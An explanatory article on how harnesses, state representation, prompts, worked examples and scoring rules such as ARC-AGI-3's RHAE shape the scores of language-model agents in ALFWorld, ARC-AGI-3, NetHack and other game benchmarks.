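# Evaluating language-model agents in games and embodied tasks: how prompts, state representation and planning horizon affect scores

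## What an agent test consists of

An agent test puts a language model in a loop where it receives observations and chooses actions until the task ends. The tasks come from text adventures, puzzle and video games, simulated households and robotics. Solving one can take many actions, whereas most language-model tests consist of questions that the model answers with a single reply, marked right or wrong.

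The score from such a test can depend on the harness as well as the model, though people tend to read it as a fact about the model alone. The harness is the software around the model that builds its prompts, keeps its history, carries out its actions and decides when to stop. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, recently ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, its set of puzzle games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other.

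### The loop

The language model inside an agent, apart from the software around it, is the backbone model. One step of the agent runs as follows, with t counting the steps:

1. The environment is in some state sₜ, hidden from the model, and emits an observation oₜ, which may leave out most of sₜ.
2. The harness encodes the observation in a form the model can read, xₜ = φ(oₜ). The encoding function φ fixes the state representation, which might be a character grid, a list of objects, prose or an image.
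3. The harness joins the instructions, the memory mₜ and the encoded observation xₜ into a prompt. The backbone model returns a reply yₜ.
4. The harness reads an action aₜ out of the reply.
5. The environment applies the action and moves to a new state, sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ), where T stands for the rules of the game.
6. The harness updates the memory to mₜ₊₁ and checks whether to stop.

The loop repeats until the agent succeeds, fails for good, or uses up its step budget, which is the maximum number of actions or model calls the test allows.

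The backbone model appears only in the third line. The rest is code that someone wrote and could have written differently. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a study of medical agents, defines a harness more compactly as three procedures, one that builds the context the model sees, one that executes the action and updates the state, and one that decides when to stop. An agent is then the pair of model and harness, and a score applies to the pair. That definition combines history, plan, environment and remaining budget into a single state. The notation above separates the environment's state from the agent's memory, because many problems arise from differences between the game's actual state and the information the model has about it.

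The word "harness" can be confusing because it has an older meaning. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) points out that software engineers had test harnesses before generative AI existed. A test harness in that older sense is separate from the program under test, whereas an agent harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is part of what the test measures, whether or not the tester wants it to be.

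The narrower term "agent architecture" means the arrangement of model calls and modules that produces each action. The simplest architecture calls the model once and uses its answer. ReAct, a prompting method from 2022, has the model write a thought between actions, and *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) credits it with formalising the basic cycle. Other architectures add a planner, or a second call that criticises the first. In *lmgame-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of six video games including Sokoban and Tetris, the tester can turn each module on or off. One module converts the screen into text, another stores the last few states and actions, and a third records lessons from failures. With memory on, the prompt contains the last N turns (each with its state, action and reward), the latest reflection and the current state.

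Memory matters most when the environment is partially observable, meaning that the observation does not fully determine the state. Two states can then produce the same oₜ but require different actions, and the agent can only distinguish them by using its memory. Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a warehouse, shows the player the whole board, so an agent could in principle play perfectly without remembering earlier moves. Super Mario Bros is partially observable because the screen shows only part of the level.

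### ALFWorld: a household in text

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a text version of a simulated household. Its six kinds of chore come from ALFRED, an existing visual benchmark: placing an object somewhere, placing two, examining one under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling one before putting it away. There are 140 test tasks in rooms that also occur in training and 134 in rooms that do not. Templates turn the state of the house into short English sentences, and the agent answers with typed commands.

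*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) uses the task "put some spraybottle on toilet" as an illustration. The task is one of ReAct's worked examples, which are solved tasks included in the prompt for the model to imitate. The opening observation places the agent in the middle of a room and lists furniture, including cabinets, a countertop, sink basins and a toilet, but doesn't reveal where the spray bottle is. In the hidden state, spraybottle 2 is in cabinet 2.

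The observation is already in English, so the harness does almost no encoding. It adds the text to the prompt and calls the model. The transcript continues with a thought that lists nine likely places for a spray bottle and proposes starting with cabinet 1, followed by the command to go there. The environment moves the agent and reports a cloth, some soap and a soap bottle. The harness appends this exchange to the memory, so the next prompt includes the unsuccessful search of cabinet 1.

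An agent that knew where the bottle was would need four actions: go to cabinet 2, take the bottle, go to the toilet, and put the bottle down. Searching makes the run longer, as does any command the environment can't execute, which returns only "Nothing happens" with no reason given.

A tester must decide what counts as a step. ReAct's transcript numbers each thought as an act, to which the environment returns "OK." Thoughts therefore use up the step budget unless the tester counts only commands that act on the household. The number of steps also depends on how coarse the commands are. In the visual version of the same house, a single "go to" becomes a series of moves and turns, so the same chore takes a robot controller several times as many steps as a text agent.

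### ARC-AGI-3: puzzles without instructions

The second environment, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is a set of 135 turn-based games, each a series of levels. The games avoid words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Each frame is a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and nothing moves until the player acts. Each game's controls are some subset of five keys, an undo and a click on a chosen cell. The foundation tested every game on ten members of the public and kept only those that at least two people could finish on first sight.

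In the ARC-AGI-3 test described in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the prompt is five short sentences. It begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and then explains how to reply and what carries over to the next turn. Each action returns only a text version of the frame and the current level. The model does not see its score or any explanation of the scoring.

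At each step in the game cd82, the harness writes out the frame as up to 4,096 cells, each a number from 0 to 15. The model replies with the name of an action, such as ACTION3. ARC Prize's documentation nominally maps ACTION3 to "left", but each game can give it another meaning, and in cd82 it rotates a container. The harness passes the action to the game, which computes a new frame (or several, if there is an animation), and the model has to work out from the numbers what changed.

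ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes one such run by Opus 4.7, an earlier Anthropic model. By step 4 the model had identified that ACTION3 rotated the bucket, and by step 6 it had observed that ACTION5 poured or dipped paint. It never inferred from these that the goal was to turn the bucket and then dip it to reproduce a target in the corner, and it scored zero.

ALFWorld's rules are mostly common sense, but the agent doesn't know where things are. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent sees the board but isn't told the rules or the goal. Some of the state is also hidden. The foundation's validation software identifies a state by the frame together with hidden variables, so different states can have identical frames.

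### The choices behind a score

The tester has to make a decision about each line of the loop. The table compares ALFWorld with ReAct's prompts to ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, the more minimal of the two conditions in ARC Prize's testing policy.

| Choice | ALFWorld with ReAct | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The goal in one line, plus two worked examples | Told to win, never told how |
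| State representation | Sentences naming numbered objects | A grid of numbers written as text |
| Actions allowed | Typed commands such as "go to" and "take" | Up to seven actions, one with coordinates, plus a reset |
| Memory | The transcript so far | Notes the model chooses to carry forward |
| Actions per model call | One | One |
| Step budget | Up to the tester | Five times the human baseline, level by level |
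| Scoring rule | Success rate, the share of runs that reach the goal | RHAE (Relative Human Action Efficiency), which compares action counts with a human baseline |

The environment alone doesn't determine any of these entries. For instance, the ALFWorld prompt in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) casts the model as a home robot, lists ten skills and requires a reply containing only a skill. Runs with that prompt and with ReAct's both produce an "ALFWorld score".

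In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) add some less visible choices. A provider's content filter can reject a request before the model processes it, and a test that checks only final answers will count this as a model failure. The inference engine, the program that runs the model's weights, can also change the output, even when the weights, input and nominal settings are the same.

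*Messier* (2026), a corpus of agent runs from many benchmarks, describes the boundaries between task, environment and verifier (the check that judges a run) as inconsistent across benchmarks. The two examples above differ in this way: ALFWorld's environment outputs English text, so most of φ comes with the benchmark, whereas ARC-AGI-3 sends numbers and the harness determines how to present them. Reporting that a test used the standard environment therefore specifies more of the setup for ALFWorld than for ARC-AGI-3.

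### Three meanings of "horizon"

Papers on agents use the word "horizon" for several quantities, and mixing them up can make compatible results look contradictory.

Planning horizon is the number of actions the agent commits to before the harness calls the model again. *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (2026) uses the term this way and warns that a moving enemy or a blocked route can invalidate a plan while the agent is still carrying it out. "Horizon" can also refer to task length, the number of correct steps a task needs. *lmgame-Bench* uses this sense when it describes Sokoban as a long-horizon game, and the task is just as long for an agent that plans one push at a time. In reinforcement learning, the horizon is often the step budget, meaning the step at which an episode stops. *Mind-Studio* (2026) uses "lookahead horizon" for the number of game frames that a simulator plays forward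 for each candidate action before the model picks one.

The sixth level of the ARC-AGI-3 game vc33 illustrates the difference between task length, planning horizon and step budget. Its task length is about 50 actions, compared with fewer than five for the first level. The structured reply format in ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* holds exactly one action, so the planning horizon is one. With a human baseline of about 50 actions, the step budget is about 250. Doubling the budget would give a stuck agent more attempts without making the puzzle easier. Letting the model send ten actions per reply would reduce the number of model calls by up to 90%, but the model would choose the last nine actions without seeing the result of the first.

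Partial observability also limits the planning horizon. The four-action solution to the spray bottle task fits into one reply, but an agent that sent it at the start would have to guess the right cabinet.

### Why one mistake affects the next step

In a question-answering test, a wrong answer to one question does not change the next. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single model call as a degenerate agent that takes no external action. An error by such an agent has no later step to affect. In the full loop, the action aₜ shapes the next state sₜ₊₁, and the reply can also enter the memory mₜ₊₁, so a mistake can reach the next prompt through either the state or the memory.

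How much damage a wrong move does depends on the game. Checking the wrong cabinet in ALFWorld wastes about one step, but a single bad push in Sokoban can make the puzzle unsolvable, however sensible the later moves are. *lmgame-Bench* grades its games by this "fault tolerance", from those where one wrong move is fatal to those where the agent can recover from many. Differences unrelated to skill can grow in the same way. Zhu and colleagues note that a slight divergence between two inference engines at one decision can change the next observation, and from there the rest of the run.

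Failed actions can also trap an agent. When a command fails in ALFWorld, the reply "Nothing happens" contains no useful feedback, so an agent that always picks its most likely command tends to repeat it. Shridhar and colleagues noticed this with BUTLER, the small network they trained for ALFWorld, and had to make it generate alternatives after a failure.

Shridhar and colleagues also compared two ways of training their text agent, which bears on how agent tests differ from question answering. One copy learned from a fixed set of expert demonstrations. Another practised in the text world, where its own commands, including the bad ones, determined what it saw next. After training on all six chores together, the copy that had practised solved 19% of tasks in familiar rooms of the visual household, against 6% for the other, and 10% against 5% in new rooms. They attribute this partly to learning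 how to recover from mistakes. The advantage was much smaller for some chores trained separately (30% against 28% for simple placing in familiar rooms), and these networks are very different from a modern language model. Still, the two copies had the same design and the same expert, so the result suggests that choosing correctly along an expert's path is easier than getting back onto it after a mistake.

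An error carried forward in memory is harder to spot, because the agent can succeed despite it. In the ARC-AGI-3 game ka59, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions while acting on the false assumption that a click teleported the active character. That assumption was good enough for the first level, but the second required matching shapes and pushing them. The model kept the assumption, turned it into a firmer rule that clicking each target would fill it, and never recovered.

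## How a run becomes a score

Opus 4.7 finished one of ka59's seven levels. Counting only finished games gives that run 0%, and counting finished levels gives it 14%. Under RHAE it can't score more than 3.6%, however few actions the model used on the first level.

### Success and progress

Success rate is the simplest scoring rule, but it counts a near miss the same as a run that made no progress. It can therefore hide large differences in progress, as the data on human players in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* show. Two of 14 players finished the game bp35 and two of 12 finished sp80, so the success rates are about equal. But the ten best plays of bp35 all cleared at least six of its nine levels, while half of the ten best plays of sp80 cleared two or fewer of its six levels.

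A progress score would distinguish those two games because it gives partial credit for milestones. But someone has to choose the milestones, and the choice can favour agents that start well but rarely finish. For example, an agent that reaches nine of ten milestones in every task has 90% progress and 0% success.

The ranking of agents can depend on the metric. *MemCo* (Liao, Liu et al., 2026) compared memory systems for agents on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, using the same backbone model throughout. G-Memory, an earlier system, had the highest progress score, at 91.3 against 82.9 for the paper's own system, also called MemCo. But MemCo had a higher success rate, at 30.5% against 21.7% for G-Memory. A third system, MemRL, used the fewest steps, about five per run compared with about ten for the others, but had the lowest success rate (8.3%). An average step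 count that includes failed runs can therefore reward an agent for stopping early.

The success rate is the relevant score for anyone who needs the task done. Progress is more useful for comparing agents that almost never succeed.

### Game points and win rates

Many games produce a score that a tester can report directly. According to *VISTA* (2026), the AI GameStore benchmark expresses an agent's points as a percentage of the median human's, so 100 means typical human play. This percentage still depends on what the game's designer chose to reward.

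In NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master, the points total is a poor guide to how close a player is to winning. The game awards points for killing monsters, identifying objects, eating and collecting gold, and winning totals range from a few hundred thousand to several million. For *BALROG*, a suite of six game environments, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) built a different scale from a large dataset of human NetHack games. For each dungeon level and each experience level, they calculated how often players who reached it went on to win. An agent's progress is the higher of the probabilities for the dungeon level and the experience level it reached, with the starting point set to 0% and a win to 100%.

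The best model tested in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57%. The scale gives very little credit for early progress because most people who get through the first few levels still lose. An agent can also exploit the scale by running straight down the stairs. It then earns the same credit with a weak character as a person at the same depth, who has usually built up a strong one on the way.

*BALROG*'s overall average also needs care, because it combines three environments that score each run as 0 or 100 with three that give partial credit. For Google's Gemini 1.5 models, the average includes zeros on the text game TextWorld, where Google's API often blocked the prompts as unsafe.

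Win rate, the share of matches an agent wins, needs neither points nor milestones, but it depends on the opponents and counts a narrow win the same as a large one. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026), a study of agents that write programs to model ARC-AGI-3 games, uses a similar measure that compares the agent with recorded human plays. The agent gets one point for each human play it beats and half a point for each tie. Whichever completes more levels wins, and if both complete the same number, the one that took fewer actions wins. OpenClaw with Opus 4.7, one of the weaker systems scored this way, had an RHAE of 5.2% but scored 16 on a scale where 100 means beating every human play, since many people don't get far in these games either.

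### What random play would score

A score means little unless we know what an agent would get by pressing buttons at random. Suppose random play earns 20 points in some game and the median human earns 100. An agent with 30 points has 30% of the human score, but it has covered only an eighth of the distance from random to human play.

The ARC Prize Foundation tried to keep this floor near zero. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, its developers ran random agents for up to a million steps to check that random play would solve each level after the first at most once in 10,000 tries. They tolerate more luck on the opening level, which serves as a tutorial and has little weight in RHAE. In the game ls20, for example, the chance of winning the opening level at random is 1 in 355.

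Even a simple success rate is reliable only if the evaluation code identifies success correctly. Liew (2026) reported in *Explore Before You Solve* that ten of the 25 public games were solvable with a single blind action. But Lehmann and colleagues found that the evaluator released with that work handles "win" and "game over" the same way, and the agent then records both as solved.

### RHAE step by step

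RHAE combines completion with efficiency. Its designers took the idea from Success weighted by Path Length, a robot-navigation score that multiplies success by the ratio of the shortest path to the path the robot took. RHAE replaces the shortest path with the action count of a person playing for the first time, so the comparison allows for some exploration. The calculation runs as follows:

1. For each completed level l, take the human baseline hₗ and the agent's action count aₗ. Failed attempts at the level stay in the count, and a reset during play adds one action. Reasoning and tool calls are free.
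2. The level score is Sₗ = min(1.15, (hₗ / aₗ)²). A level the agent doesn't complete scores 0.
3. Average the level scores over all n levels of the game, giving level 1 a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on: (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n).
4. If the agent completed k levels, cap the game score at (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n).
5. Average the game scores over all games.

The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* differs from step 2 by applying the cap before squaring, as min(1.15, h/a)², which would allow a level score of 1.32. The surrounding text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give a maximum of 115%. *OPINE-World* (2026) reports that the official scorecards apply the cap after squaring, so the printed formula appears to be an error. Some papers, including Liew's, have copied the printed version.

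The error in the printed formula matters for strong agents. If an agent reaches the cap on levels 1 and 2 of a three-level game, the official rule lets it take up to 8% more actions than the human on level 3 and still score 100% for the game, while the printed formula would allow up to 21% more.

Because of the cap in step 4, extra efficiency on one level can offset a slow level but never an unsolved one, as explained in *Witness* (2026), a puzzle benchmark that borrows the metric.

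### One run under several rules

Agent A plays a three-level game. It finishes level 1 in 10 actions, the same as the human baseline, and level 2 in 40 actions, where the human needed 20. It fails level 3. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0, so the weighted average is (1 + 2 × 0.25 + 0) / 6 = 25%. The cap for two completed levels is 3/6 = 50%, which has no effect here.

Agent B finishes all three levels but takes twice as many actions as the human on each.

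| Rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Full-game success | 0% | 100% |
| Levels completed | 67% | 100% |
| Levels completed, weighted by level number | 50% | 100% |
| Weighted efficiency without squaring | 33% | 50% |
| Squared efficiency without weights | 42% | 25% |
| RHAE | 25% | 25% |

Agent A, which never finishes the game, can get the same RHAE score as agent B, which always finishes it slowly. If B took three times as many actions as the human, it would score 11% and rank below A.

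### What the human baseline means

The baseline for a level is the upper-median action count among first-time players who completed it. If four or five people completed the level, the baseline is the third-lowest count.

Before April 14, 2026, the second-best player set the baseline and the level cap was 1.0, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). ARC Prize gave two reasons for the change. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the best action count impossible to reach, and a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%. ARC Prize estimated that the new rules raised scores by only half a percentage point, but it replaced 15 of the games with new versions on the same day. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) warns that comparisons across that date mix the effects of the agent, the games and the scoring.

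ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the environments. OpenAI, in the post on its harness experiment, estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set. These can both be true because ARC Prize's figure counts games that at least two people finished, while OpenAI's averages the scores of testers, most of whom did not finish most of the games they tried. ARC Prize's table for the 25 public games adds up to 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42%. A player who gets stuck scores zero on all remaining levels, which carry the most weight. Players also lose points on levels they finish more slowly than the median.

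In *momom2's shortform*, the forum user momom2 had earlier estimated the human average at between 40% and 80%, reading it off ARC Prize's graphs with help from Claude. ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, had the same gap. At least two people had solved each task, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports no known case of a person scoring 100% on the set used for the leaderboard.

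An agent at 50% RHAE is about level with the average tester, rather than half as good. An agent at 100% has matched the typical successful player on every level, which is much harder. The baselines for later levels come from fewer people, since only those who solved the earlier levels reach them. Two people finished the last level of sp80, and by ARC Prize's rule the slower of them sets the baseline.

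Other benchmarks have borrowed the formula without the human testing. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) applies it to a maze benchmark with 70% of the step limit as the reference, and calls that figure a pragmatic threshold, not a calibrated human baseline. *Witness* uses the average count from its own team's successful plays. Scores from these tests are not on the same scale as ARC Prize's. Squaring amplifies the difference, so a reference count 10% higher raises any score below the cap by 21%.

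### The case for squaring, and against

The foundation argues for squaring the score because a linear score is too generous. A linear score would give 50% to an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person, which makes a clearly inefficient player look respectable. Squaring lowers that to 25%, and it lowers the score of an agent that takes ten times as many actions from 10% to 1%. It also makes it hard to earn much credit by trying everything until something works.

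Critics object that the penalty falls on exploration, which the games require. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists it as a "quadratic exploration penalty". momom2 sees no good reason for the penalty and argues that the metric is most informative only near human performance. The arithmetic supports the second point. An agent that goes from 1 to 1.1 times the human action count loses 17 points on that level, while one that goes from 3 to 3.3 times loses 2. Near the human baseline, small differences in how much two agents explore can look like large differences in ability, while big improvements far from it barely change the score.

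Extra actions lower the score more on short levels. Five extra exploratory actions reduce the level score to 20% when the baseline is four actions, but only to 83% when it is 50. The level weights mostly cancel this out, because short levels tend to come early, where they count for less. In a seven-level game with baselines of four actions on level 1 and 50 on level 6, an agent otherwise at the baseline would lower its game score by 2.9 points by taking five extra actions on level 1, and by 3.7 points by taking them on level 6.

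The step budget is a bigger problem for agents that explore a lot at first. Levels come in order, so an agent stopped on level 1 also loses every level after it. In its report, the foundation calls the effect of its cut-off at five times the baseline on scores negligible, because a level finished that slowly earns at most 4%, but that figure covers only the level itself. Suppose an agent needs 60 actions to work out a ten-action first level and then matches the human on levels 2 and 3. It would score 84% without the cut-off and 0% with it. This pattern is plausible, since ARC Prize observes that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's mechanics.

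### When agents reach the top of the scale

RHAE is capped at 100%, and strong agents now reach that score. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, in the harness that preserves its reasoning, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The cap hides most of that margin. In the first round of tests by Lehmann and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both scored 100.00 on the public games, but Sol took 7,766 actions and Opus 5 took 6,641.

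An agent can also finish a game in fewer actions than the human baseline and still score below 100%, because RHAE scores each level separately. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness in which the model writes programs that predict the game. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the harness finished all 25 public games, each in fewer actions than the human baseline, but got the maximum score on only 19. With Sol, it got the maximum score on 21 games, but its average score was lower, at 96.7% compared with 99.2% for Fable 5.

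Raw action counts can distinguish between agents that all score 100%, provided they completed the same levels. Lehmann and colleagues compared four methods of using a world model with Opus 4.8. The method that used the fewest actions (9,442) completed 162 levels, while another used 10,354 and completed 166. The first method's action count is lower partly because its runs hit their limits sooner on games they never finished.

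None of these counts includes the cost of running the model. In a later round of the same study, GPT-6.2 Sol reached 100.00 in 6,626 actions, almost the same number as Opus 5. Its run cost about $31 in model fees, compared with $2,986 for Opus 5 less than four months earlier.

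## Instructions, worked examples and advice in the prompt

With the game and scoring rule fixed, a tester can still reword the prompt without changing its meaning, swap its worked examples for others, or add advice on how to play. A change in the score means something different in each case. If rewording alone changes the score, the test is measuring something besides skill at the game. A strategy guide makes the task easier, so we would expect a higher score. Worked examples fall between these two cases because they can teach strategy, the format of the commands, or both.

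### Same rules, different wording

Researchers were concerned about prompt wording before most agent tests existed. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as separators, spacing and capital letters, and found that the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B on some tasks varied by up to 76 percentage points. Those tasks needed only a single answer, but in a game an early difference can also affect later steps.

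Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMO*, tested the effect of prompt wording with Kuhn poker, a two-player game with a three-card deck (jack, queen and king). Each player puts in one chip and gets one card, then the players check, bet, call or fold. Whoever has the most chips after three rounds wins. Six models (GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3-235B) played a round-robin tournament under each of five prompts. The prompts describe the same game but address the model as a gladiator, a computer system, a sage in a temple, a friend at a game night or a spy.

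To compare the resulting leaderboards, Xie and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which checks for every pair of models whether two leaderboards put them in the same order. If C pairs are in the same order and D pairs are in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Six models make 15 pairs. If the model in fourth place under the gladiator prompt comes first under the spy prompt and the others keep their order, it has overtaken three models. Three pairs reverse and 12 don't, so tau is (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6. The study uses tau-b, a variant that adjusts the denominator for ties.

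Tau varied widely across the ten pairwise comparisons of the five prompts' leaderboards, and pairs of models often swapped places. In their conference slides, Xie and colleagues suggest that small changes in wording affect how a model interprets the rules, the legal moves and good strategy. Each move then becomes part of the opponent's context, which amplifies the difference.

Luck could also explain much of the change in rankings. Xie and colleagues don't report repeating the tournament with an unchanged prompt, and a three-round game with three cards depends heavily on the deal. If luck alone set the six models' rankings, tau would average 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.35, and about half of the comparisons would be negative. In the study's other experiments, GPT-4o-mini's win rates varied widely even with the default prompt unchanged, with a standard deviation between runs of about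 45% of their mean, averaged over five games.

The five prompts aren't quite equivalent, either. Only the friendly one says that the two players can't hold the same card, though a careful reader could infer this from the size of the deck. The gladiator prompt calls for "RUTHLESS tactical brilliance", while the friendly one says there's no pressure. A model that matches the prompt's tone may well bluff more as a gladiator, which would be a reasonable response to the instructions rather than a sign that the model is fragile.

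### What the worked examples teach

The two worked examples in ReAct's ALFWorld prompt always show the same kind of chore as the one the agent has to do. ReAct reported that adding thoughts between the actions raised the success rate of PaLM, a Google model, from 45% to 71%. To find out which part of the prompt was responsible, Verma and colleagues varied the worked examples while keeping the new chore and the household the same. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, extended the work to more models and added a baseline without thoughts.

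Some of the variations change the thoughts:

- **Thoughts first** gathers all the thoughts into one plan at the start, and drops details the agent couldn't know before searching.
- **Thoughts first, no names** also replaces names with general terms, so a spray bottle becomes "the object".
- **Placebo** replaces each thought with a generic line about taking a deep breath and working step by step.
- **Reversed** swaps the order of the sentences within each thought.
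- **Failures** adds two commands that don't work, each followed by "Nothing happens".
- **Explained failures** adds a thought after each failed command saying why it failed.

The others change what the examples show:

- **Synonyms** makes 36 substitutions in the examples, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", while the real chore keeps the original names.
- **Different details** changes the destination and adds pointless repeated actions.
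- **Shortest solution** goes straight to the object, with no searching.
- **All six chores** gives one example of each kind of chore.
- **One other chore** and **two other chores** replace one or both examples with a different kind of chore.

The table shows success rates in percent.

| Worked examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 (0314) | GPT-4 (0613) | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thoughts | 34.3 | not tested | 70.0 | 43.3 |
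| ReAct's original | 27.6 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| Thoughts first | 46.6 | 43.3 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Thoughts first, no names | 41.0 | 33.3 | 26.6 | 46.6 |
| Placebo | 30.0 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Reversed | 28.3 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Failures | 43.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| Explained failures | 41.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Synonyms | 1.6 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| Different details | 30.0 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 46.6 |
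| Shortest solution | 20.1 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| All six chores | 32.0 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 50.0 |
| One other chore | 28.3 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| Two other chores | 1.6 | 0 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

Moving the thoughts to the front raised the older GPT-4's success rate from 23.3% to 43.3%. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that thoughts help because they come between the actions. The newer GPT-4 scored highest, at 70%, with no thoughts in the examples. Adding them lowered its score by 43 points but raised PaLM's by 26.

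The GPT-4 and Claude results come from only 60 chores, ten of each kind, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The journal version's confidence intervals for these models are also too narrow, with widths that match a sample of 100. With 60 chores, a score near 40% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

The claim that placebo thoughts work about as well as real ones holds up reasonably well for the GPT models, but the content of the thoughts seems to have mattered for Claude. The older GPT-4 solved 22 chores with the placebo and 14 with ReAct's thoughts, which is weak evidence that the placebo is better. Claude 3 Opus solved 34 chores with ReAct's thoughts and 18 with the placebo, a difference much less likely to be due to chance.

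Every model's score collapsed when the examples showed two other chores, and the drop is far too large to be noise. Bhambri and colleagues point out that the chores share up to 80% of their actions, and conclude that the models were retrieving and imitating the examples rather than reasoning about the task. In a further test, GPT-3.5 Instruct dropped from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to place one object and the task was to place two.

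Part of the collapse may have a simpler explanation. ReAct's prompt doesn't list the commands that the household accepts, so the agent has to learn them from the worked examples. In the version with two other chores, an agent that had to put an object somewhere saw examples of examining an object under a lamp. Those examples can end without an object being put down, so the agent may never have seen the command it needed. The synonym test has a similar problem. An agent that copies "cupboard" from the examples gets "Nothing happens", because the household only accepts "cabinet". Neither problem explains the drop from 52% to 9%, since placing a second object uses the same commands as placing the first.

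Newer ALFWorld prompts often state the commands or rules separately from any worked examples. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) tells its agent to use ReAct and gives it a description of the format and a list of the available commands at each step, but no worked examples. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) likewise lists the permitted commands and has no examples. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) keeps a worked example and also explains that "Nothing happened" means the last action was invalid. An agent with a list of commands has less need for examples to copy, but its task is also easier because it can choose from the list instead of working out what to type. Readers therefore can no longer tell from the label "ReAct" what was in the prompt.

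No one seems to have repeated the ReAct experiments on models from 2025 or 2026, though EmbodiedBench, a benchmark of embodied tasks, has its own ablation of worked examples. The results above are best read as a finding about models from 2023 and 2024 given a prompt with no command list.

### Advice about how to play

*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a direct test of advice. Agents played Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. They played it ten times with the rulebook, a card database and a map, and could take notes. The score is the number of objectives achieved out of 21, and an experienced human player reached 20.

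In a second condition, the agents also got a strategy guide containing all the advice one experienced player could think of. The guide raised scores by 2 to 3.5 objectives, or about 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. Epoch AI considered this gain modest, given that the guide was close to an answer key. The three models tested (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) still scored far below the human expert.

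The kind of mistakes the agents made may explain why the guide didn't help more. Damage in this game is called "fatigue". It removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The expert took about 0.6 fatigue per round, random play took 3.5, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 without the guide. Advice to avoid fatigue is simple, but following it requires working out every round which threats to deal with and which cards to spend on them.

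In late July, Epoch AI replaced the guide with one that recommends a specific deck and lists steps to follow during play. It reported that the new guide had a larger effect, but not how much larger. The gain of 2 to 3.5 objectives is therefore the effect of one particular guide, and is weak evidence of the most that advice could add. But an agent given such specific advice needs less strategic judgement, so its score increasingly reflects how well it follows instructions.

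A single fact can sometimes help an agent more than general advice. Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored perfectly on over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, earlier models had used the card without realising its full potential, and the best human participant had also found the trick. Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted to measure learning in general, not whether an agent finds one trick. Explaining the trick in a guide would have made the original version of the game a much weaker test of learning.

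An agent can also write its own advice. In the main experiment in *MEMO*, a model plays 2,000 games against itself, extracts lessons from them, and adds the lessons to its prompt while searching for better instructions. One lesson from a trading game was that opponents value goods differently, which is not stated in the rules. The method raised GPT-4o-mini's average win rate over five games from 25.1% to 49.5%. In an ablation on three of the five games, the model won 23.8% of games with the default prompt, 27.1% with the search alone, 34.2% with the lessons alone, and 48.1% with both.

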